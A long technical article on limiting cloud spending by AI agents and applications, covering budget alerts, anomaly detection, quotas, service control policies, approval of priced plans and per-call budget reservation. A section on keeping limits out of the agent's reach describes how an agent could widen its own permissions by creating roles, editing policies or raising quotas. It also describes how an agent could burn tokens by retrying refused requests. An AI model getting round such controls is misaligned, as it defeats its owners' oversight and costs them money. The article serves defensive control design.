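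The failure may have happened because Amazon could not tell which project was responsible for which costs. A senior employee told the Financial Times that "it's difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs". If several projects call a model from one account, the bill shows only their combined total unless each project's calls are labeled. Even with labels, a Google budget can filter by only one, and Microsoft notes that some types of Azure resource don't support tags in usage data. But someone at Amazon eventually worked out this project's cost and compared it with a budget, so the information existed or could be reconstructed.

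The project may also have had nobody responsible for monitoring its budget. The plan included a budget, but none of the reports mentions an alert connected to it or a person assigned to check it. A budget in a project plan can't trigger an alert until someone enters it in a budgeting tool and chooses who receives it. The recipient needs the authority to stop the work.

Attention is harder to judge. Amazon had an internal leaderboard, since dropped, that ranked staff by how much they used AI. In May 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) covered reports that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their numbers. Where heavy use earns recognition, a manager could easily take a rising bill as a sign of progress. However, no report links the leaderboard to the failed project.

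Ownership seems the most likely weak point, because a budget existed and nobody acted on it for so long. Poor cost attribution may have made the owner's job harder. Jacobs says Amazon's engineers are now working on automated limits and better real-time tracking of spending. An automatic limit could help even if nobody is watching, but faster tracking would still need an owner to act on it.

### Why alerts are still worth having

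A basic alert costs almost nothing. AWS doesn't charge for budgets without actions or for the first two budgets with actions. Budget Controls for AWS costs $1 a month for an encryption key, plus small charges that depend mainly on how often resources change. One alert on the Amazon project could have saved over a million dollars if someone had read it and stopped the work.

Alerts also cover charges that more specialised controls miss. A quota on servers doesn't limit data traffic, and a budget check before each call to a language model doesn't include the cost of a forgotten database. A budget for the whole account counts all of these, including charges from services that nobody expected the agent to use. Google's alerts-only budgets work with every Google Cloud service. Its newer budgets with a spending cap react faster but work with only some services. However, a Google budget restricted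 to certain projects leaves out charges that don't belong to any project, such as support fees. A cloud budget also can't count what the agent spends at another company, such as a model provider that bills separately.

Owners can set alert thresholds much lower than automatic shutdown thresholds, because a mistaken alert wastes only a few minutes of someone's time, while a mistaken shutdown can take a shop offline. If the alert threshold is too low, though, messages arrive every month and people stop reading them. Providers try to reduce this problem with anomaly detection, which compares spending with a learned baseline instead of a fixed amount.

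Giving the agent a separate account makes a low alert threshold practical. Suppose the account normally costs $50 a month and its owner sets an alert at $60. If the agent leaves on servers that cost $10 an hour, spending passes the threshold within six hours, and AWS sends the email at most 36 hours later, when the servers have cost up to $420. In a shared account with a $1,000 threshold and no other spending yet that month, the same servers could cost $1,360 before anyone received an email.

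## Detecting unusual spending from bills and from activity logs

A fixed threshold works well in an account with small, steady costs, but badly where costs rise and fall. Suppose a company spends about $1,000 on a normal weekday and $400 on a Saturday. If an agent wastes $300 one Saturday, the day's total is $700, which is still less than on a normal weekday, so a daily threshold high enough for weekdays won't trigger an alert. Anomaly detection compares that Saturday with earlier Saturdays and flags the extra $300.

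### From a baseline to an alert

A detector forecasts a baseline cost for each service, allowing for growth and for weekly or monthly patterns. It then compares the actual cost with the forecast and filters out differences that don't merit an alert. According to its documentation, Vantage's cost-monitoring software splits the bill into separate series, such as data transfer on Amazon EC2, and trains a forecast for each on up to six months of daily costs. It flags a day as a candidate anomaly if the cost exceeds the forecast's upper bound, and alerts the customer only if the anomaly also passes an alert threshold.

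The simplest textbook score divides the surprise by the usual variation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the actual cost, μ is the expected cost and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the cost normally varies. If Saturdays cost $400 on average with a standard deviation of $50, a $700 Saturday scores 6, which is extreme. If the standard deviation is $200, the same Saturday scores 1.5 and looks ordinary.

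AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, a free part of Cost Explorer, uses a more elaborate model, but its severity rating follows the same logic. AWS rates a small spike in consistent spending as high severity and a big spike in irregular spending as low severity. Faults are therefore harder to detect in an agent whose normal costs are erratic.

For each anomaly, AWS reports the cost impact, which is actual minus expected spending, in dollars and as a percentage of expected spending. In a sample message, a service expected to cost $300 cost $1,301, an impact of $1,001 or about 334%. The default filter sends alerts only for anomalies with an impact above both $100 and 40%. AWS says the filter doesn't affect detection, so smaller anomalies still appear in the console, and lowering the filter can't reveal spending that the model didn't classify as anomalous.

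### How long AWS takes

AWS runs the detector about three times a day on Cost Explorer data, which can be 24 hours old. The detector ran once a day until May 2024 (AWS, 2024).

AWS (2025) also changed its detection method in November 2025. The old method compared the cost of an unfinished day with the totals of complete days. If a service normally cost $100 a day and a fault doubled its spending from midnight, the cost by noon would be $100, the same as a normal full day. The new method uses the cost of the latest 24 hours, which at noon would be $150 because it includes $50 from the previous afternoon and evening. The data still has to arrive first, so AWS continues to say that detection can take up to 24 hours after the usage.

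The default alert adds more delay. AWS sends a daily email at midnight UTC listing the previous day's ten most expensive anomalies, so the owner won't hear about an anomaly detected at 04:30 for another 19.5 hours. An owner who relies on this email could wait 48 hours in total, which is no better than the daily alert considered earlier.

Immediate alerts from AWS Cost Anomaly Detection require an SNS topic. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod got an error when it tried to switch an email subscription to immediate delivery, so it created an SNS topic and subscribed the email addresses to it (*I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"*, 2025).

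*What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at* (Kodaka, 2026) describes a VPC endpoint, a private network connection to AWS services, that began costing an unexpected $4–5 a day on 9 March. AWS flagged the anomaly but didn't send an alert at first because the alert threshold was $20. The first alert came on 16 March, when the unexpected cost had reached $28.99. At $4–5 a day, the total would have passed $20 on about 13 March, so the threshold probably explains only part of the week's delay.

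Kodaka deleted the endpoint the same day, but AWS kept sending daily alerts until 20 March. Someone who gets alerts after fixing a fault could easily think the fix had failed. Kodaka explains that the alerts stopped once the model had relearned the spending pattern, and that if the endpoint had stayed, the model would eventually have treated the waste as normal. Alerts about a disk that an agent created and never deleted can therefore stop while the disk still costs money.

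### Why a new agent is hard to monitor

AWS needs ten days of usage history before it can detect anomalies in a service that is new to the account. A new agent often uses such services, and if the owner gives it a separate account, that account has no history at all. The owner also knows least about how the agent behaves during these first days. An agent with a one-week deadline would finish before detection began. At the DN42 incident's average of $272 an hour, ten days of spending would come to about $65,000.

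Wasteful spending can look normal on the eleventh day. If the agent has wasted a steady $200 a day since it started, all the available history includes that waste. The detector can flag a further rise, but it has no period without the waste for comparison.

Percentages also can't be calculated when the expected cost is zero, so AWS shows the impact as "N/A". An owner can avoid this by setting the alert filter to a dollar amount alone.

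An old, busy account has enough spending history, but an agent's spending there may be too small to stand out. One set of the DN42 servers costs $258 a day, which would raise a $5,000 daily EC2 bill by about 5%, well below the 40% filter. Monitoring the agent's account or tag separately would make the rise easier to see. However, a monitor for a whole account adds up all its services, so a fall in one can hide a rise in another. AWS gives the example of an equal fall in server costs cancelling out a spike in storage costs. A monitor inside the account that checks each service separately would catch the spike.

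A separate account is still the better choice for an agent, provided that a low budget alert covers the first ten days.

### The $30,141 Bedrock bill

In April 2026 an AWS customer ran experiments with Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. According to Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026), the customer had first set up Cost Anomaly Detection for AWS services, with alerts for rises of at least $100 and 40%. The customer never received an anomaly alert, but the invoice thirty days later showed $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges and $675.07 for supporting infrastructure. The experiments had also used up $8,026.54 in promotional credits.

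The Bedrock charges averaged about $1,005 a day, ten times the dollar threshold, but the alert failed because AWS billed Claude through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, and Cost Anomaly Detection did not monitor Marketplace charges. AWS stated this exclusion in its user guide, named Claude on Bedrock as an example and told customers to use AWS Budgets for these charges. But the customer had chosen to monitor "AWS Services" and could reasonably have assumed that this included Bedrock.

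Finout, which sells cost-monitoring software, tells the story second-hand and doesn't name the customer. It doesn't explain what the experiments were or whether an agent ran them, but the cause it gives matches AWS's guide.

A budget could have limited the damage. If the customer spent at a steady rate, a $1,000 monthly budget would have run out after about a day. The alert would have followed within 36 hours, by which time the customer would have spent roughly $2,500. The alert might have come later if the budget subtracted credits.

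On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) extended Cost Anomaly Detection to third-party models on Bedrock, except in China and GovCloud, AWS's regions for US government work. Customers with AWS's standard service monitor don't need to change anything. According to Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, a set of AWS study notes, customers still need a budget to track other Marketplace charges.

The August change alone might not have saved the April customer much money. If this was the account's first use of Claude on Bedrock, the detector would have needed ten days of history, and by then the bill would have been about $10,000.

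### Google's early anomalies

Google's standard anomaly reports arrive the next day. In July 2026, Google announced early anomalies, a faster version for AI services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes this version as alerting customers before Google reports actual costs. Google builds a seasonal baseline of daily costs for each service in a project and compares it with near-real-time estimates. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* gives an expected delay of 20 to 40 minutes after usage.

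| | AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | Google's standard anomalies | Google's early anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost data | Cost Explorer, after discounts | Usage costs before promotional credits | Near-real-time estimates |
| Delay | Up to 24 hours, and up to 24 more for the email summary | Next day | 20–40 minutes expected |
| Coverage | AWS services and, since August 2026, third-party models on Bedrock | Projects on the billing account | Certain AI services, in preview |
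| Alert threshold | Owner can change it | Owner can change it | Google sets it |

The early estimates don't appear in Google's cost reports, so a recipient who opens a report to check an alert may not see the unusual spending until later. But the alert names the project and the three billing items behind most of the rise, so the recipient can investigate those first.

The feature covers few services. Google Cloud's documentation lists only the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its platform for building with AI models, and Nambi's announcement adds Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. Neither lists ordinary servers, so the feature would not have caught the DN42 agent's servers if the agent had been working on Google Cloud. Owners also can't lower the threshold for early anomalies, even for an agent that should cost only a few dollars a day.

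A delay of 20 to 40 minutes would let thieves spending €7,000 an hour on Gemini, as in Rosada's case, run up about €2,300 to €4,700 in charges before anyone could respond. A loop like the accounting agent's, at $833 a minute, would run up roughly $17,000 to $33,000. Alongside early anomalies, Google announced spending caps that automatically stop usage of the same services.

Some vendors offer similarly fast detection for servers. DoiT advertises detection within 30 minutes for Amazon's servers and databases and for Google's servers, without waiting for billing data.

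### Alarms on commands and usage

A customer can do something similar on AWS by monitoring the agent's actions and estimating their price. InfoQ recommends setting alarms on three commands before giving an agent its first credential: RunInstances, which starts servers; CreateStack, which builds a group of resources from a template; and InvokeModel, which sends a request to a model on Bedrock. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, suggests alarms on RunInstances for large machine types, which would produce fewer messages.

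To estimate a burn rate, the owner needs a small program that keeps count:

1. EventBridge passes each successful RunInstances command to the program.
2. The program reads the machine type and the number of servers, then looks up the list price.
3. It adds their hourly price to a running total and subtracts it when someone stops or deletes them.
4. It sends an alarm when the total passes a limit.

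Suppose the DN42 operator had approved five servers at $10.75 an hour and set the limit at $15 an hour. If the agent had created a second set after half an hour, the estimated hourly cost would have risen to $21.50. Even if the log entry had taken five minutes to arrive, the alarm would have gone off when the servers had cost about $7. The program should also check every few minutes which servers are actually running, because one missed event would leave its total wrong from then on.

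The calculation is different for model calls because one call can contain anywhere from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand tokens. Bedrock normally sends counts of calls and tokens to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, where an owner can set an alarm that goes off within minutes. Multiplying the tokens used per hour by their prices gives the burn rate. If a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, an agent that uses 60 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens an hour is spending $69 an hour.

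In a quiet account, such an alarm can be very sensitive. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude models, an average of $583 an hour. At that rate, an alarm set at $5 of tokens an hour would have gone off within minutes, and it would rarely have gone off otherwise. InfoQ also suggests anomaly detection limited to Bedrock, but before 19 August 2026 that would have missed the Claude charges.

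A pattern of behaviour can also trigger an alarm. A post on AWS re:Post describes a monitor for Bedrock that flagged an agent making 22 tool calls per request instead of the usual three. The agent's cost had tripled. The system's gateway costs about $2 an hour, or nearly $1,500 a month, which is hard to justify for an agent that spends less than that.

Alarms based on logged commands miss costs that grow without a new command. A server that sends data out of AWS adds to the bill, but CloudTrail doesn't record each gigabyte. If data transfer made up much of the DN42 bill, an estimate based on servers alone would have been far too low. Stored data can also grow without a new command. The owner can add alarms on network traffic and storage, but has to think of them in advance.

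The list of commands can be incomplete too. An agent that creates a database uses a different command from one that starts a server, and changing an existing stack doesn't produce a CreateStack event. EventBridge rules apply to one region, so the owner must set them up in every region the agent can use. An estimate based on list prices will be too high if the owner gets discounts.

Bills and activity logs are most useful together. According to AI Radar, which summarises AWS announcements, AWS's assistant Amazon Q can now connect a cost anomaly with the commands logged in CloudTrail and the identities that sent them. If each agent has its own identity, the owner can then tell which one to stop. Kodaka's alert, by contrast, gave the type of charge but not the endpoint responsible.

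### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company monitors 200 services every day for a year. On a normal day, each service has a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm. Five real faults occur during the year, and the detector catches four.

False alarms = (200 × 365 − 5) × 0.005 ≈ 365

Share of alarms that are real = 4 / (4 + 365) ≈ 1.1%

The company gets about one false alarm a day and one useful alarm every three months. The detector raises no alarm on about 99.5% of normal days, but there are nearly 15,000 normal days for every fault. Even if it caught all five faults, only 1.4% of its alarms would be real.

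These rates are invented, but frequent alerts are a real problem. Classmethod logged 91 notifications from one production account in 55 days. Some may be repeats, because AWS sends further alerts while an anomaly continues, and the log doesn't show how many came from real faults. One anomaly AWS recorded in that account was a monitoring service that cost $5.80 when the model had predicted $2.51.

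Reporting only anomalies above a minimum size reduces false alarms. If this filter removed 95% of the false alarms in the example and kept all four real ones, about 18% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, small faults go unreported until they grow.

Monitoring fewer services also helps. An account for one agent might use three services, which would produce five or six false alarms a year at the same rate. If the agent had one fault a year and the detector had an 80% chance of catching it, about one alarm in eight would be real. A person can investigate six or seven alarms a year, but probably won't investigate 369 with the same care.

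### Letting a detector stop resources

An automatic stop is worthwhile if the money it saves on real faults exceeds the damage from mistaken stops:

p × S > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the share of alarms that are real, S is the average saving from stopping a real fault and C is the average cost of a mistaken stop. With 365 false alarms and four real ones, S must be more than 91 times C. If a mistaken stop wastes $20 of someone's time in a test account, each correct stop must save more than $1,825. For a shop that loses $5,000 per mistaken stop, each correct one must save more than $456,000. S includes only the money still to be spent when the alarm arrives, so automatic stopping is harder to justify on day-old data.

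How many mistakes the owner can accept also depends on what the detector does. Temporarily removing an agent's permission to start servers is easy to reverse, so the owner can accept many mistakes. Deleting a database may be impossible to reverse, so a person should approve it. The monitor on AWS re:Post only proposes stops, so even these need an operator's approval.

An error in a cloud provider's billing system can also trigger many false alarms at once. In July 2026, AWS showed customers inflated cost estimates, some in the quadrillions of dollars. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* traces them to a pricing error in the system that calculates estimated bills. The error affected Cost Explorer, the billing console and the Cost and Usage Reports. AWS acknowledged that customers might have received false budget and anomaly alerts (The Stack, 2026). AWS's own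 alarms detected the problem at 7:46 p.m. Pacific time on 16 July but did not stop the calculation or alert its engineers, who learned of it from customers more than four and a half hours later.

tbreak, a technology site, points out that customers with automatic reactions could in theory have shut down healthy services. A second alert based on the same billing data would not have prevented this. A check against running servers and token counts could have, because neither would have shown a matching rise.

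Requiring two signals to agree can remove most false alarms. If two detectors in the 200-service example made their mistakes independently, both would raise a false alarm on the same service and day less than twice a year. They would both catch about three of the five faults, so around 64% of joint alarms would be real. In practice their mistakes would overlap, since a successful product launch raises both usage and cost. The second signal also has to be fast, because a stop that waits for the bill to confirm what the activity log shows would again be delayed by a day.

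Requiring the signals to agree before sending a message is a bad idea, however, because one may be missing. beSharp's *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool* describes a customer who switched to Mantle, a newer endpoint for calling models on Bedrock. CloudWatch showed the calls but not their token counts, and the billing data arrived about a week late. The customer's $100 budget alarm did not go off until spending had reached $56,000. CloudWatch still had the data needed for an alarm on the number of calls.

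## Quotas and permissions that limit what an agent can create

Quotas and permissions apply before a resource exists, whereas detectors can react only after an agent has started spending. The billing lag therefore doesn't affect quotas and permissions. They also let an owner calculate an agent's maximum spending rate before giving it credentials.

### How a quota limits the burn rate

AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of 5 virtual processors per region, shared by most ordinary machine types. Types with graphics processors, AI chips or very large memories have separate quotas that default to zero. AWS may give new or little-used accounts lower quotas.

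Suppose an owner has raised the ordinary quota to 64 processors. The agent can start one m8g.12xlarge, the 48-processor machine from the DN42 scan, but AWS refuses a second because the total would be 96. The agent can still use the remaining 16 processors for smaller machines. At the m8g.12xlarge's price of $2.15 an hour, or about 4.5 cents per processor, all 64 processors cost $2.87 an hour.

The same quota also covers machine types that cost more per processor, so the worst case depends on the most expensive one. With several quotas, the owner adds up the worst cases:

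B = q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂ + …

B is the highest possible burn rate, each q is a quota, and each p is the highest hourly price of one unit under that quota. If the most expensive ordinary type cost $0.15 per processor per hour, 64 processors would cost $9.60 an hour. An owner who relies on a daily alert may need 48 hours to respond, and could lose at most $461 on running servers in that time.

A stopped server doesn't count towards the quota, but its disks still cost money. An agent that repeatedly starts a new server and then stops it can therefore accumulate disks without reaching the quota.

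Some quotas convert to money more directly. Computas' *Google Cloud quotas* shows how to limit a project to scanning 100 terabytes of data in BigQuery, Google's service for querying large datasets. Computas says scanning that much data costs about $500.

### Why the limit can be higher than it looks

Quotas apply per region, so an agent that can use ten regions with a quota of 64 each could run 640 processors and spend $96 an hour. The owner can prevent this with a service control policy (SCP), a rule that an organisation's management account imposes on its other accounts. AWS's *General examples* includes an SCP that denies most actions outside chosen regions.

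A quota may also have risen since the owner last checked it. AWS increases server quotas automatically as an account's usage grows. In November 2025 AWS (2025) added an optional feature that does the same for quotas on other services. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, the feature's "Auto-Adjust" mode requests an increase whenever usage passes a threshold, so a runaway agent could raise its own quotas by using more. The feature can also send notifications without changing any quotas, which suits an agent's account better. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* lists notification thresholds of 80% and 95% of a quota, and the messages typically arrive within an hour.

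An agent can request a quota increase itself if its credentials allow it. AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* says that AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff.

Owners may have to request a lower quota. An older answer on AWS re:Post says this takes a support case. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* says customers can request a lower quota for a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation. A folder quota counts usage in every project inside it, so an agent can't get around it by creating another project in the same folder. As a safety check, Google rejects a cut of more than 10% unless the request includes a setting to force it. Computas found this in the documentation for Terraform, a tool that manages cloud resources from written descriptions.

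The processor quota also doesn't cover some charges that can be much larger than the price of a server. One m8g.12xlarge using a tenth of its full network speed could send about 1,000 gigabytes out of AWS every hour. At $0.09 a gigabyte, that traffic would cost $91 an hour, more than 40 times the server's hourly price. The quota doesn't cover stored data or a three-year commitment to pay for capacity either.

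### Quotas on model calls

Bedrock's main quota for calls to AI models limits tokens per minute. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) gives a default of 5 million tokens and 1,000 requests a minute for that model. At $3 per million tokens, this allows $15 of spending a minute, $900 an hour or $21,600 a day. The real maximum depends on the mix of input and output, because output usually costs more and AWS counts it against the quota at a rate that varies by model.

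Bedrock also has a daily token quota, but it adds little protection. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* gives the default as the per-minute quota multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day, so an agent can use its full per-minute quota all day without exceeding the daily one.

Each model has its own quota in each region. Bedrock's two endpoints, the addresses to which programs send calls, also have separate quotas for the same model, according to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock*. AWS Fundamentals, a training site, lists 1,106 quotas for Bedrock. Adding them up would take a long time, and the total would be far too high to reassure anyone. It is more practical to deny the agent every model except the one or two it needs, which leaves only a few quotas to add.

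### Denying expensive types and models

An SCP doesn't grant permissions, so the agent still needs an IAM policy that allows each action. Towards the Cloud explains that if an SCP at any level of the organisation denies an action, no policy lower down can allow it.

AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* includes a rule that blocks the launch of any server except a t2.micro, a small machine with one processor. AWS lists it at $0.0116 an hour in Northern Virginia. The rule doesn't limit how many t2.micros the agent can start, so the owner still needs the quota.

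| What the agent can start | Highest cost per hour | Over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 64 processors in one region, t2.micro only | $0.74 | $36 |
| 64 processors in one region, at the m8g.12xlarge's price | $2.87 | $138 |
| 64 processors in one region, at $0.15 per processor | $9.60 | $461 |
| 64 processors in each of ten regions, at $0.15 per processor | $96 | $4,608 |

A rule that checks a resource only at creation can miss later changes. Another of AWS's examples allows only one type of disk, gp3. AWS warns that someone could still create a gp3 disk and then convert it to another type, because the rule checks the type before the change.

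The owner can restrict models by listing the ones to block or the ones to allow. A list of blocked models goes out of date as soon as AWS adds an expensive new one. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* therefore recommends a policy that denies access to all models except those it names. The same approach works for servers, since AWS also keeps adding machine types.

### The $14,000 stolen-key bill

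The three-person agency that lost $14,000 in a day to stolen keys had given those keys far broader permissions than its software needed. InfoQ's account is based on a LinkedIn post by AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt. The team had used its existing access keys to experiment with a Bedrock chatbot. It planned to use Haiku, Anthropic's small and relatively cheap model, and expected a bill of less than $100. But the keys had a ready-made policy called Bedrock Full Access attached to them.

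Until October 2025, customers had to turn on each Bedrock model before using it. That month, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that models AWS runs on its own servers would be available by default, and AWS updated the Full Access policy to match. Customers still had to submit a one-time form before using Anthropic's models, but an agency that had already used Haiku would have submitted it.

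An IAM policy that allowed calls only to Haiku would have blocked calls to every other model. AWS publishes such a policy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agency would only have had to change the model's name. However, the attackers could still have used Haiku. InfoQ doesn't report which Claude models they called, so it is unclear how much of the $14,000 the policy would have saved.

The agency could have blocked the Haiku calls too with an IAM policy that accepted calls only from its own server's IP address. The stolen keys would then have been useless on the attackers' computers, but they would have worked on the server itself if the attackers still controlled it.

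The default quota of 5 million tokens a minute for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have prevented the $14,000 bill. At $3 per million tokens, that amount buys about 4.7 billion tokens, or an average of 3.2 million a minute over a day. However, AWS may have given such a small customer a lower quota.

### Credentials that expire

The agency's keys were static, so they worked until someone revoked them. InfoQ recommends IAM roles instead, which give a program temporary credentials. The attack cost an average of $583 an hour. If the stolen credentials had expired after an hour, the thief could have spent only about that much, unless the thief could get new ones from the server.

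A key's lifetime has to be short to limit spending. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a rule against creating Bedrock keys that last more than 30 days. At $14,000 a day, a thief could still spend $420,000 before a 30-day key expired. The same page has a stricter rule that blocks Bedrock keys altogether.

Expiry is less useful against an agent that overspends with its own credentials. If its software renews them automatically, the agent can keep creating servers. Otherwise, it can't create more once they expire, but it also can't delete the ones it has already created, so someone else needs permission to delete them.

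### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

These limits are reliable only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to change them. An agent that can edit IAM policies can give itself access to another model, and one that can create roles can make a new role with broader permissions and switch to it. The owner should also deny the agent permission to request quota increases, open new accounts or remove its account from the organisation.

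An SCP is useful here because it also applies to any role the agent creates. But Towards the Cloud notes that SCPs don't apply to the management account or to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. If a small company with only one account creates an organisation from it, that account becomes the management account, and SCPs don't limit an agent working there. The company has to move the agent to a new account for SCPs to apply.

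AWS sets some of these rules itself in the limited-release version of its service that offers monthly spend limits. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* lists service control policies (SCPs) that stop everyone in a project from leaving the organisation, editing AWS's managed roles, changing billing settings or enabling more regions. When a project nears its spend limit, AWS adds a policy that blocks the creation of new resources. If the customer turns on advanced features, AWS removes the rules on billing and enabling regions but keeps the other two.

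A separate account also gives the agent its own quotas, so it can't use the high quota that a busy shop needs or use up the shop's quota. The account can also have its own SCP. Instruqt, a software training platform, lets course creators attach an SCP to a temporary AWS account, and the example in its *AWS SCP Policies* allows only one type of server.

### Having a person approve a priced plan

Quotas and SCPs can't tell whether a permitted server is a sensible purchase. A person can, if the agent has to submit a plan before creating anything. CloudFormation and Terraform can both list the resources they are about to create, and AWS publishes server prices through an interface that a program can query. A small program could combine them:

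1. The agent writes a template and asks for a list of the changes.
2. The program looks up the price of each resource and adds up the hourly and monthly cost.
3. A person approves or rejects the plan.
4. A separate role, which the agent can't use, creates exactly what the person approved.

The monthly figure matters because an hourly price can look harmless. The DN42 agent's five servers cost $10.75 an hour, which comes to $7,740 over 30 days. Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, an agent could keep applying an approved template and create any number of servers without asking again.

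The estimate leaves out costs that depend on use, such as data traffic and calls to Lambda functions, so the plan should include an expected amount for each. Approval also takes time, and someone who receives 30 requests a day will probably stop reading them closely. It makes sense to let the agent create cheap resources within a quota and require approval only for expensive ones and long-term commitments.

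### A limit in dollars

Amazon Braket, which rents out time on quantum computers, can enforce a dollar limit before it runs a task. *Amazon Braket Introduces Spending Limits for Quantum Processing Units*, by Trenev, Dwivedi and Mohammad, describes the process. Each task specifies a number of shots, which are runs of a program. Braket multiplies the shots by the list price and rejects the task if the cost exceeds what remains of the customer's limit for that device. Otherwise it immediately deducts the full cost from the remaining limit, a technique called a reservation.

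Suppose a device costs $0.30 per task plus $0.01 per shot, and its spending limit is $100. A task with 1,000 shots costs $10.30. An agent stuck in a loop can submit nine such tasks, which cost $92.70, but Braket rejects the tenth because only $7.30 remains. If one of the nine then completes only 700 shots, Braket returns $3 to the limit, which leaves $10.30, enough for one more task. Cancelling a task before it runs returns its full cost to the limit.

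The Braket limit works without billing data because each task's maximum price is known in advance. It covers only ordinary tasks on quantum processors. Trenev and colleagues refer customers to AWS Budgets for simulators, notebooks and the conventional servers that some quantum jobs use. Deleting the limit removes the restriction, so the agent must not have permission to delete it.

AWS can't price an ordinary server the same way because the launch request doesn't include an end time. An m8g.12xlarge costs about $52 if someone deletes it after a day and nearly $19,000 if it runs for a year. AWS could check that the customer has enough money for the first hour, but it would then have to keep checking and stop the server when the money ran out.

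A fixed end time would limit the server's rent but not its traffic charges. If AWS guaranteed to delete the server after eight hours, the rent could not exceed $17.20, and AWS could deduct that amount at launch. An owner can write a program that deletes the agent's servers after a set time, but the rent is then capped only if the program works.

### What tight limits cost

Low quotas can also hinder legitimate work. *16 days, 4 channels, no AWS Bedrock quota fix*, by the small software company Ziva, describes how AWS limited the company to 10 requests a minute for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with a default of 10,000. Over two weeks, AWS refused 14% of Ziva's Haiku calls and 16% of its calls to the larger Opus model. AWS rejected Ziva's request for an increase, saying that quotas "help you avoid large bills" and that it needed to see more usage first. Ziva replied that the quota was preventing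 that usage. It asked about a smaller increase, but AWS's request tool did not accept figures below the default. After 16 days, Ziva said it was staying with another provider.

This is one customer's side of a dispute, but other customers have had similar trouble. In AWS re:Post's *Amazon Bedrock ThrottlingException on all models*, a user whose Bedrock quotas were all zero couldn't get a reply even to "Hi". The user's request for a quota increase had been pending since 11 April 2026.

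A limit on requests caps a customer's bill, but only loosely, because Bedrock charges by the token. At $1 per million tokens, ten requests a minute cost $0.60 an hour if each has 1,000 tokens, and $120 an hour if each has 200,000. Ziva also pointed to per-token charges, but was only partly right to conclude that a request limit doesn't protect customers from large bills. A token quota would protect them better and block fewer small requests.

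A quota can block the extra servers a shop needs during a sale, and AWS warns that an increase might take a couple of days. It tells customers to allow for traffic spikes and failover (spare capacity in case a server fails) when they choose a quota. But leaving room for a spare 48-processor server would double the quota that a single server needs, and an agent in the same account could use that room too. This is another reason to keep the agent and the shop in separate accounts.

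SCPs can block more than the owner intended. Some AWS services start servers on a customer's behalf, so a rule against new servers needs exceptions for those services. AWS's *How do I resolve SCP conflicts that prevent access to Amazon Bedrock* explains that a rule against AWS Marketplace purchases can also make Bedrock models unavailable, because customers need Marketplace permissions to subscribe to some models.

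The person who hits a limit may not understand why their request was refused. Classmethod's *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a refusal that a developer can't fix by editing their own IAM policy, because the organisation's service control policy (SCP) causes it. AWS advises organisations to tell developers about such rules and to plan for legitimate exceptions. An exception with an end date is safer than a permanent one, because people tend to forget exceptions once the work is finished.

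An agent can also waste money when AWS refuses to create a server. The refused server costs nothing, but the agent may try other sizes and regions, and the owner pays for the model tokens used in each attempt. The owner can reduce this waste by listing the permitted server types and regions in the agent's instructions and telling it to ask a person when AWS refuses a request. If the agent ignores those instructions and keeps trying, a server quota won't limit the token costs.

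## Budget checks and circuit breakers before each paid call

Amazon Braket can enforce a limit in dollars because it can calculate a task's maximum price before running it. The same is nearly true of a call to a language model, since the caller knows the length of the input and can limit the length of the output. An owner can therefore put a small budget program between the agent and the model. The program adds up the cost of each call as it happens, without waiting for the bill.

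The budget program has to run outside the agent and hold the only credentials for the paid service. An agent with its own key could call the service directly and skip the check.

### Reserving money before a call

The program keeps three figures: the budget B, the money already spent S, and the money R that it has reserved for calls still in progress. It handles each call in four steps:

1. It calculates m, the most that the call could cost.
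2. If S + R + m is no more than B, it adds m to R. Otherwise it refuses the call.
3. It sends the call to the model.
4. When the provider reports the tokens used, it subtracts m from R and adds the true cost to S.

The maximum cost comes from the provider's price list:

m = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

At the prices of Amazon's Ergo model, a call with 20,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,000 costs at most 3.2 cents. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 2.3 cents and the program returns the remaining 0.9 cents to the budget. The program should count the tokens itself, because an agent's estimate of its costs may be wrong.

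### When many workers share a budget

The check and the reservation in step 2 have to be one indivisible step. Suppose an agent's 20 workers have spent $95 of their shared $100 budget, and each is about to send a $2 call. If the program only checks how much is left, all 20 workers can read the same $5 balance and send their calls, which brings the total to $135. If it checks and reserves in one step, the first call raises the committed total to $97 and the second to $99. The program refuses the third because it would bring the total to $101.

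Without reservations, the possible overshoot grows with the number of workers. A hundred workers could have taken the same budget to $295.

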